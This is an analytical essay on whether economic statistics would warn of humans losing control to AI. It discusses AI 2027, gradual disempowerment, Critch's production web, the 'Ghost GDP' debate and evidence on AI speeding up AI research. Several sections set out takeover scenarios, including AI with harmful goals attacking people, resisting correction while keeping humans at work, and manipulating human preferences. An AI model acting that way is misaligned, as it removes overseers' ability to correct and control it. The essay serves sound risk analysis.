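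Kokotajlo answered with estimates that world output grew by 0.27 percent a year in both the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, 0.12 percent between 1600 and 1650, and 0.40 percent between 1650 and 1700. Growth had been higher, at 0.47 percent, between 1300 and 1350. An observer could therefore have dismissed the earlier increases as noise or recovery from disasters, and would have had good reason to suspect a lasting change only around 1700. Kokotajlo said the point of no return had passed by then.

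The critic compared this to American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with observers accepting only at the end of the second doubling that something fundamental might have changed. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought for a wide gap between growth and the point of no return. He also agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth would probably accelerate there first.

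The precedent still shows that a small technological advantage can bring great power before it transforms production. European states needed ships, weapons and organization to dominate distant coasts, and they acquired these while most Europeans still worked the land. The precedent is weaker evidence that growth statistics would have given no sign of the change, because growth was already rising in at least one leading country. The comparison with AI is also loose, as Kokotajlo warns. Europeans came from outside most of the societies they dominated, whereas AI would be developed and sold within the economy it took over.

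### GDP when people concentrate power

More recent cases make it easier to measure how GDP behaves when political control changes. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers who held office between 1900 and 2020. They define populists as leaders who claim to be the only true representatives of the people against a corrupt elite. They caution that populists are not the same as autocrats and note that few became full dictators, but checks and balances, judicial independence and press freedom typically weakened under them. Of the 58 periods of populist rule that had ended by December 2020, only 20 ended through an election or a term limit.

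To estimate the economic effect, Funke and colleagues compared each country with a weighted combination of other countries, chosen to match its GDP as closely as possible over the 15 years before the populist took office. The country's GDP per person stayed close to the combination's for the first two or three years afterwards, then fell behind. After 15 years it was about 10 percent lower.

A shortfall of 10 percent over 15 years amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. A country that would otherwise have grown at 3 percent would grow at 2.3 percent, which few people would read as a sign of weakening institutions. The researchers could detect the effect because they averaged many episodes and compared the affected countries with unaffected ones. If AI took control in every major economy at about the same time, researchers would have no such unaffected countries for comparison.

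The comparison with an AI takeover has limits. Output fell behind under populists, while AI might raise it. Populists also often came to power after economic trouble, so GDP gave some advance warning. In the researchers' model, a banking crisis raised the probability of a populist taking office by more than 40 percentage points. An AI takeover would not need to follow a recession. The main estimates also cover only leaders who came to power between 1946 and 2004, which excludes Hitler and Mussolini. The study is therefore good evidence that GDP can look ordinary for several years while leaders weaken the limits on their power, but it is a poor guide to how GDP would change if people lost control altogether.

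### The economy in "AI 2027"

Looking back on his essay, Kokotajlo stood by it and made a stronger claim. He wrote that the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated, and that most of the risk from AI came from scenarios in which the point of no return came first.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, is a detailed fictional scenario of how humans might lose control of AI before economic growth accelerates. The leading company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50 percent faster than they would without AI assistants. The company's internal systems then start to become more capable than the ones it has released. Because these internal systems are best at AI research, the public learns about the most advanced abilities later and later.

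The economic effects at this stage are large for the industry but small for the world economy. Over 2025, AI companies' revenues triple and annual spending on data centers doubles to $400 billion, only about 0.4 percent of world output.

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, separates obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both are serious, AI and the economy advance together over decades. Alexander and his co-authors think that AIs that are better at research would get around much of the shortage of computing power by using it more efficiently. If they are right and factories still take years to build, AI abilities could improve greatly before output did.

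A superhuman AI researcher appears in September 2027, and the story soon splits into two endings. Developers slow down in one, but in the other they keep racing, and by November AI is better than people at politics. The economic transformation follows in 2028, when the robot economy begins to double about once a year. By 2029 people have realized that they are obsolete, and only a few niche industries still trade with the robots. By comparison, the most extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, has GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. A robot economy that doubled every year would grow by that much in about five months.

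According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an AI with harmful goals could openly attack people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In this ending, output booms well before the open attack, as Christiano would expect. But the choice between slowing down and racing comes in the autumn of 2027, before the boom, so a government that waited for GDP to accelerate would miss the chance to choose.

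AI 2027 acknowledges that much of its scenario is guesswork, and by the time it was published, Kokotajlo's median date for very rapid AI self-improvement had moved from 2027 to 2028. Still, the order of events in the scenario suggests a limit to his original argument. AI systems need chips, electricity and repairs, all of which people currently provide. To operate without people, an AI would first have to automate much of this work, which would probably raise output. But an AI could stop people from correcting it while keeping them at work, and it would not have to wait for the economy to change to do so.

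## The case that control could erode while the economy booms

In most of Kokotajlo's scenarios, GDP gives no warning because it has not yet changed. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which GDP could rise a great deal. People would grow richer while losing influence, and anyone who judged the transition by the national accounts would probably call it a success.

### Why economies serve people

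Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies serve people largely because they depend on human workers and customers. Their example is a cup of coffee, which someone in a rich country can buy almost anywhere. Farmers, shippers and baristas make this possible mainly because they want to be paid, and customers have money to spend mainly because they work for pay too. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP.

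People also steer the economy on purpose, through strikes, boycotts and donations. Kulveit and colleagues think this deliberate influence matters less than the everyday choices of workers and customers, which hardly anyone thinks of as control. Every economy so far has depended on people, so it is easy to mistake that dependence for a permanent feature of markets.

Earlier machines did not end the economy's dependence on human workers. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to know which sums to do. AI might eventually do both, along with any new work that people would otherwise have moved into.

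### How people could lose economic influence

The process begins with delegation. A company whose managers review every purchase and every hire will be slower than a rival that leaves these decisions to AI, so competition pushes companies to delegate even if their managers would prefer not to. An AI workforce is also easier to expand than a human one. A company can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people, and few comparable rules apply to AI.

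Automation can happen sooner because people expect it. If students think AI will take over translation, for instance, fewer will train as translators, and employers will come to depend on AI sooner.

Labor income then falls as a share of output, though perhaps not smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise during the first years of automation, which would look reassuring, and then collapse before machines can do every task.

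If households earn less and don't receive money from another source, they have less power as consumers. Companies then have less reason to make what households want and more reason to serve other customers, including other companies and AI systems.

Meanwhile, AI systems make more spending and investment decisions. Companies let them choose suppliers and projects, and households let them choose products, so AI systems may direct even money that belongs to people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise so many decisions made so quickly.

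This delegation might still be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that people could be permanently disempowered while remaining prosperous. But they point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument therefore have to explain why people would lose the ability to take back the decisions they delegated.

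Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture influence one another. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for favorable laws and pay to shape public opinion, and when they succeed, they earn more money to spend on both. People might notice this happening and still find it harder to stop each year.

### Ownership and redistribution

A falling labor share does not by itself mean that people are losing control. If machines did all the work in the three-firm economy, the labor share would be zero. But if every household owned an equal stake in the firms, households would still receive the whole $1,000 and decide how to spend it.

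Something milder happened in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person grew but wages stagnated, so most of the gains went to people other than workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, notes that the economist Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels.

Ownership would protect most people only if they owned enough and could keep it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can), argues that labor-replacing AI would entrench those who already hold power and reduce society's incentive to care about everyone else. That concentration of power would be a disaster for most people, but it would not be an AI takeover if the owners remained in charge.

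Even the owners could lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that existing wealth may not be enough to keep power when growth is rapid. It is weaker evidence for an AI takeover, because the aristocracy lost power to other humans.

Owners also need someone to enforce their claims. In a later essay, *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit observes that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company. The right has value only while the state is able and willing to enforce it.

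Governments could instead tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues agree that redistribution could keep people well off, but think it would move the problem from the economy to the state. Most governments now depend on taxes from their citizens, so they need those citizens to be productive. A government that depended on AI profits instead might come to resemble the "rentier states" that depend on oil revenue. Such states can use the money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to answer to the public. A government that paid most household incomes could also threaten to stop paying them, and its citizens could no longer put pressure on it by refusing to work.

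Brady (2026), in *The viral 'Ghost GDP' essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*, is more hopeful about politics. In a democracy every consumer has a vote, so people who lost their incomes could demand a share of the gains. They would probably have the most bargaining power early on, while the government still needed their taxes and work. But rapid GDP growth might make it seem there was no hurry.

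### Richer people with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic necessities even though the economy as a whole is wealthy.

To illustrate the first, suppose GDP is 100 and people direct 95 of it, while AI systems direct the other 5 without meaningful supervision. GDP grows by 10 percent a year and human-directed spending by 3 percent. Prices and population stay the same.

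| Year | GDP | Human-directed spending | AI-directed spending | Human-directed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 5 | 161 | 110 | 51 | 68% |
| 10 | 259 | 128 | 132 | 49% |
| 20 | 673 | 172 | 501 | 26% |

If people spend on themselves the money they direct, their living standards rise by about a third in ten years, and most would remember it as a very good decade. Yet by its end they direct slightly less than half of the economy, and after another decade only about a quarter.

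The national accounts measure GDP but don't record who makes spending decisions. Statisticians would see GDP growing fast, consumption rising and investment probably taking a larger share of output, as they would in an ordinary investment boom. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

Christiano would be partly right in this example, since everyone would see from growth of 10 percent a year that something extraordinary was happening. But the growth would look like success, and governments seldom try to stop whatever is causing a record boom.

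Growth could even be faster if people received less. In the earlier formula for a fully automated economy, reinvesting a quarter of output gave 19 percent growth. If AI managers reinvested half instead, growth would rise to 44 percent, but the amount left for people to consume would at first fall by a third. If people kept receiving the other half of output, their consumption would overtake its old path in a little over two years, but nothing in the formula guarantees that they would keep receiving it.

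The human-directed share is an imperfect measure of control. If the share were only 26 percent, people might still be able to shut down or redirect the systems that handle the rest. They might already have lost that ability at 90 percent if those systems ran the army and the power grid.

The share may also overstate people's influence. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old whose parents can easily change what she wants, often just by explaining consequences or showing her something new. If AI systems shaped people's tastes this way, people would direct some of the 128 only in name.

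### When necessities become unaffordable

Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on if human customers became too poor to be worth serving. Products that require little besides computing, such as virtual entertainment, might still be abundant.

The main statistics would probably behave differently in the two outcomes.

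| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | Grows fast | May still grow |
| Household consumption | Rises, but more slowly than GDP | Falls, at least for necessities |
| Prices | Steady or falling for most consumer goods | Necessities become expensive while digital products become cheap |
| Labor share | Falls toward zero, but households have other income | Falls toward zero, and other income is too small |

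The average price level might not show that poor households can buy less. Suppose households spend half their money on food, housing and energy and half on entertainment and other services. If the first group becomes 40 percent more expensive and the second 40 percent cheaper, a price index that uses the original spending shares does not change. But a poor family that spends everything on food, housing and energy can now buy 29 percent less with the same income.

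Absolute disempowerment would be hard to miss, because statisticians publish individual prices as well as price indexes, and people would notice that they were going hungry. But it would be a late sign, because by the time AI-run companies could price people out of land and energy, people would probably have lost much of their power to respond.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had told a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon replaces many of the managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials, real estate and utilities trade more and more with one another, forming a "production web" that can run without anything from the outside. Most of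 the companies replace their human workers within a few years, giving them generous retirement packages, and people enjoy an abundance of cheap goods.

Each company roughly tries to maximize production, but its actual goals are encoded in a large network of parameters that nobody can interpret. Eventually even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. The courts are little help, because American competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are harmful, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people die out.

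Critch tells the story in several versions to show that competition could lead to the same end whichever jobs AI took over first. But GDP figures would look quite different from one version to another. In one, the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies. Auditors lose their paper trail, and statisticians presumably would too, which might leave much of the boom unrecorded.

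In another version, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract companies, and their GDP and exports boom. Stricter countries either follow or become less important. GDP growth gives no warning here, and it also rewards countries for weakening their oversight.

But a fully automated company could still be loyal to its owners. It could trade in the same network, produce just as cheaply and pay its profits to shareholders, who could spend them as they liked. Competition drives out inefficient companies, but a loyal AI is not obviously less efficient than a disloyal one. People would lose control only if the companies' AI had the wrong goals or if keeping it loyal made the companies less efficient.

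Critch assumes the first, while Kulveit and colleagues emphasize that oversight slows companies down. How much it slows them matters. Suppose two companies start out the same size, but careful oversight reduces one company's growth from 10 percent a year to 8. After 20 years the other company, still growing at 10 percent, is 44 percent larger. That advantage builds slowly enough for a government to respond by requiring the same oversight of both. Competition between countries is harder to manage, since no government can impose its rules on all of them.

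Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. This was on top of other risks from AI. He thought it would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. These figures are his personal judgment. The production web scenario shows one way it might happen, but gives little reason to choose 50 percent rather than 5 percent.

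### "Ghost GDP"

*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), by the financial research firm Citrini Research and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, tells a less extreme story but attracted far more attention in February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, AI has replaced many office workers, who now spend less, so companies lose sales and cut costs by buying more AI. American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak. According to *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, a reply on LessWrong, Bloomberg partly blamed the essay for a real fall in the stock market.

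The essay popularized the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Its example is a cluster of computer chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan without their consumer spending.

Taken literally, this is impossible, because all recorded output has a buyer and is somebody's income. The economist Brian Albrecht makes this objection in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026). In the scenario, labor's share of American GDP falls from 56 to 46 percent in four years. Albrecht points out that those ten points go to the owners of capital, who either spend the money or save it, and their savings finance investment. In a report that Lichtenberg summarizes, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities similarly argued that the scenario requires these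 owners never to spend their income.

In one of the scenario's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Suppose its sales stay the same and its AI supplier buys nothing from other firms.

| | Change in income |
|---|---|
| Company's employees | −$30 million |
| Company's profits | +$15 million |
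| AI supplier | +$15 million |
| Total | $0 |

GDP doesn't change, but this holds for the whole economy only if somebody spends the $30 million that the employees used to spend. If the owners spend it on yachts or data centers, GDP holds up and still consists of real products, but for different customers. If nobody spends it, sales and GDP fall.

The scenario describes the second possibility. Nominal GDP grows quickly at first, but by the second quarter of 2027 real GDP has shrunk for two quarters in a row. The decline appears late in the figures because well-paid workers can live on their savings for two or three quarters after losing their jobs. But GDP does eventually show the recession, so the scenario is a poor example of people losing out during a lasting boom.

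Albrecht also thinks falling prices would stop the spiral, because people can buy more when services become cheaper. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* adds that AI which replaces $100 of labor would soon cost $7 and then 70 cents, leaving large savings for customers or owners. These are strong arguments against a permanent collapse in demand, but a recession is still possible because prices and investment may take time to adjust.

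In the scenario, federal receipts run 12 percent below projections because the American government mainly taxes people's work. According to the LessWrong reply, this isn't a serious problem because a government with a rapidly growing economy can tax something else. Several readers answered that AI profits could escape taxation more easily than wages, for example by moving to tax havens. If they are right, redistribution would become harder as more people came to need it.

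The rule that all output has a buyer refutes Ghost GDP but not gradual disempowerment, because the buyer need not be a person or buy on a person's behalf. Albrecht quotes a fellow economist as saying that investing in AI makes sense only if somebody has the income to buy what it produces. In Critch's production web, other automated companies have that income and could keep buying from one another as long as they had materials and energy.

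*Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* reaches a similar conclusion. Greater productivity can't make everyone worse off at once, because somebody must receive the extra output. People could all become worse off only if AI systems received it, and the paper predicts that an AI takeover would quickly follow.

### Kulveit's dispute with economists

Albrecht thinks standard economics is enough to understand what AI will do. Kulveit had argued three weeks earlier that it could be seriously misleading. Most economic models assume that only people make decisions and only capital can be owned, but advanced AI might both make decisions and be owned. Models also assume that people consume for their own benefit. Kulveit thinks that if AI systems owned capital and had their own goals, their spending should probably count as consumption too. An economy could then have plenty of consumption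 without much benefit to people.

They disagree most clearly about comparative advantage, the principle that a less capable worker should sometimes do a task because the better one has more valuable things to do. In Albrecht's example, AI is 100 times as good as people at coding and ten times as good at caring for patients. AI could do an hour's worth of human care in six minutes, but in that time it could also do coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who provides the care gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense to leave the care to people.

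Kulveit answers that AI doesn't have to give up coding to do the caring if somebody can start another copy. Having AI do the caring then costs only as much as running that copy. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but their pay could fall to one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, or a tenth of a cent an hour if the minimum were $10. Employers might not hire them even at that wage, because working with slow and easily confused humans would cost more than it was worth. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) also finds that in the long run wages approach the cost of the computing needed to replace the work, while labor's share of GDP falls toward zero.

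Computing is still scarce, however, which supports Albrecht's case in the short run. According to Lichtenberg, Flight argues that replacing office workers would take orders of magnitude more computing power than companies now use. The extra demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would keep people wherever they were cheaper. Comparative advantage could therefore protect wages for some years, but less and less as computing became cheaper.

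A sympathetic reader commenting on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* asked which economic models reach the wrong conclusion. The reader said that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labor share don't seem to depend on whether AI systems are consumers or can change people's preferences. The reply cited work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Philip Trammell. It gave odds of about one in a thousand that Acemoglu's central assumptions would hold and about one in a hundred that Trammell's would, but relied on analyses by an AI model for detailed criticism.

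The reader was right about growth, since GDP can grow explosively no matter who consumes the output. Kulveit's criticism matters more for forecasts that people will benefit. An economist who assumes that people will own the machines, and that governments will protect their ownership, will find that growth makes people richer, but those assumptions would fail if people were losing control.

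## Which AI abilities arrive first

Christiano and Kokotajlo both expect AI to become very good at paid work and at gaining power, but they disagree about the timing. In the formula for warning time, Christiano expects G, the date when AI can speed up growth, to come well before C, the date when AI can end human control. If he is right, companies should spend some years selling AI that does ordinary jobs before anyone has AI that could overpower a government. Kokotajlo thinks C could come soon after G or even before it, because AI might find one effective route to power before it automates the roughly 30 percent of tasks needed to speed up growth.

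By the end of 2026, the evidence on abilities that could help an AI system gain power mostly concerned AI research and hacking. Being good at AI research does not make an AI system powerful, but it could make every other ability arrive sooner, including the dangerous ones. Hacking is a more direct route to power, since it can give access to computers that people rely on. The evidence on ordinary work came from AI companies' sales and from tests on freelance projects.

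### AI that speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, an index that combines many benchmark scores has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps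 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research abilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure as they grow.

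METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said the information could help other AI developers go faster. Outsiders have a plausible central estimate with a wide range around it, and must rely on METR's word that the redacted evidence supports that estimate.

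Even in the published evidence, the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that Anthropic made one unusual jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. Economists had little chance of seeing in GDP an acceleration that customers could not see in the products they were buying.

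Two weeks later, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). In March 2026 its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, completed an estimated 23 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46 percent without help. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they gave the agents, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable work.

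The agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' poor research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's 2026 models, but said an AI agent had helped produce key insights for its successor. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

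Anthropic reports a similar change, with its Claude models leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish such figures, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power.

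Both companies have an interest in appearing to be ahead, and their measures differ too much to compare. But METR's evidence, which comes mostly from one company, also indicates that AI was doing a substantial share of AI research by late 2026, though not yet alone. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

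### Why research inside a laboratory barely affects GDP

When an AI company uses its own model for research, it makes no sale. Suppose the print shop in the three-firm economy trains an AI system and uses it only to design a better one. Nobody buys the system, so the shop's sales do not change. Statisticians count software that a company develops for itself as investment, but value it mainly by what it cost to make. If the shop spends the same amount as last year and makes twice as much progress, the accounts show the same investment.

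The sums are also small compared with a national economy. OpenAI values the median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, based on the prices it charges customers. If a laboratory had 2,000 researchers who each used that much on 250 days a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, or about 0.004 percent of the United States' annual GDP of more than $30 trillion. Even if statisticians counted every dollar as final output and the laboratory then used ten times as much, the change in GDP would be far smaller than the usual revision to a quarter's growth rate.

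National accounts record data centers as investment, but the figure is the same whether the computers answer customers' questions or train the next model.

The developer will normally sell the better model eventually, and the revenue will then appear in the accounts. Christiano expects competition to make this happen quickly, but it has not always done so.

### A model with restricted access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies so they could secure their software first.

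Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a software flaw from working out how to exploit a known one, and measured the second skill with an index of about fifteen benchmarks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, was about three months ahead.

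The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use for finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with several other AI tools.

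The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes an improvement over earlier models, most clearly in simulated multi-stage attacks. As Quinn noted on the news site Digit, the institute could not establish whether the model could do serious damage to well-defended systems.

This case partly supports Kokotajlo, because a company had an ability that matters for power before most customers could pay for it. The company judged the ability dangerous and kept it off the market. Hacking ability is also unlikely to raise GDP much even when it is sold, because its main legitimate use is to prevent losses, and prevented cyberattacks do not count as additional output.

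But the restriction lasted only about two months. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The first GDP estimate for the quarter was not yet due. A seven-month lead over the trend in one skill is also short compared with the five-year delay that made growth come too late in the earlier example. If a takeover comes before growth speeds up, slow deployment is likely to be a bigger reason than secret models, unless companies start to hold models back for much longer.

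### Commercial use is growing too

AI companies' sales have grown very fast, as Christiano's forecast requires. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini models, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing at a rate that would multiply it eightfold in a year. In a later essay, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion by July.

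That is about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and even this figure overstates the companies' contribution, because revenue is not value added. AI companies spend part of their revenue on renting computers. That rent also counts toward GDP, except for the part the owners spent on imported chips. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing contracts, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

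Revenue can also understate how useful AI is. Todd notes that AI services are probably worth more than they cost, because competition from free models keeps prices down. A customer who pays $20 for work worth $200 gains $180 that never appears in the AI company's sales, though some of it may appear as higher output elsewhere.

AI revenue would soon be large if it kept growing at its recent pace. If sales quadruple each year from $100 billion in mid-2026, they reach $400 billion in mid-2027 and $1.6 trillion in mid-2028. If half of this is value added in the United States and none of it replaces other production, AI sales add about half a percentage point to economic growth in the first year and nearly two points in the second. People would notice an extra two points, but growth would still be well below the roughly 9 percent that Kokotajlo would count as a clear acceleration. Sales may also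 grow more slowly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, although 47 percent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

Tests of paid work also show rapid progress. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance computer projects that clients paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

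| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours that OpenAI's agents completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Research tasks of 4–8 hours that OpenAI's agents completed unaided | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic's AI research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

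The percentages in the table measure different things, so comparing them does not show whether AI is better at research or at freelance work. They suggest, however, that both abilities rose steeply within about a year of each other. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will become a superb researcher while remaining useless to ordinary companies, so it favors Christiano on this point.

The 41.3 percent score measures performance on freelance projects, so it does not mean that AI can do 41 percent of jobs. A freelance project has a clear brief and an end, whereas a job involves finding out what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes. More than half of the AI's projects still fell short, and a client who doesn't know which ones has to check them all. The index also covers only remote computer work, which leaves out nursing, construction and farming.

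### How much faster research could become

Kokotajlo expected no warning from economic growth, partly because AI research might advance faster than the economy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks this may be close. She calculates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves, using METR's estimate that overall progress has doubled. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

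AI progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. AI assistance mainly affects the algorithms, so they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. For example, if algorithms supplied 60 percent of earlier progress, they would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

But better algorithms also take more than clever researchers, who need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally:

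speed of algorithmic progress = √(speed of researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments is unchanged, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as much work in the same time, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Even more work is needed as researchers use up the easy ideas and good ones become harder to find. Cotra roughly estimates that the work would have to speed up tenfold, as if every researcher did ten days of work each day. Using a simple extrapolation, she calculates that if progress continues to compound, superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) would arrive within a year.

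The result depends heavily on the assumed speed-up in overall progress. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, which was METR's estimate with all developers' models included, algorithms need to improve about 1.7 times as fast and researchers' work needs to speed up less than threefold. Cotra notes that informal reports from Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about twelvefold, close to her figure. Such reports have looked too high before. In response to talk of a fourfold gain in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offered a low-confidence guess of about 1.55. But skeptical forecasts have been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

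The main counterargument is that experiments may limit research much more strictly than Cotra's formula implies. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and programming and five for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks. Even if AI does that part instantly, the project still takes five weeks, so it can't go more than twice as fast. On this view, METR may have measured a speed-up that is already near the limit. Cotra's formula has no such limit, but faster progress takes a disproportionate increase in work. A hundredfold increase makes algorithms improve ten times as fast.

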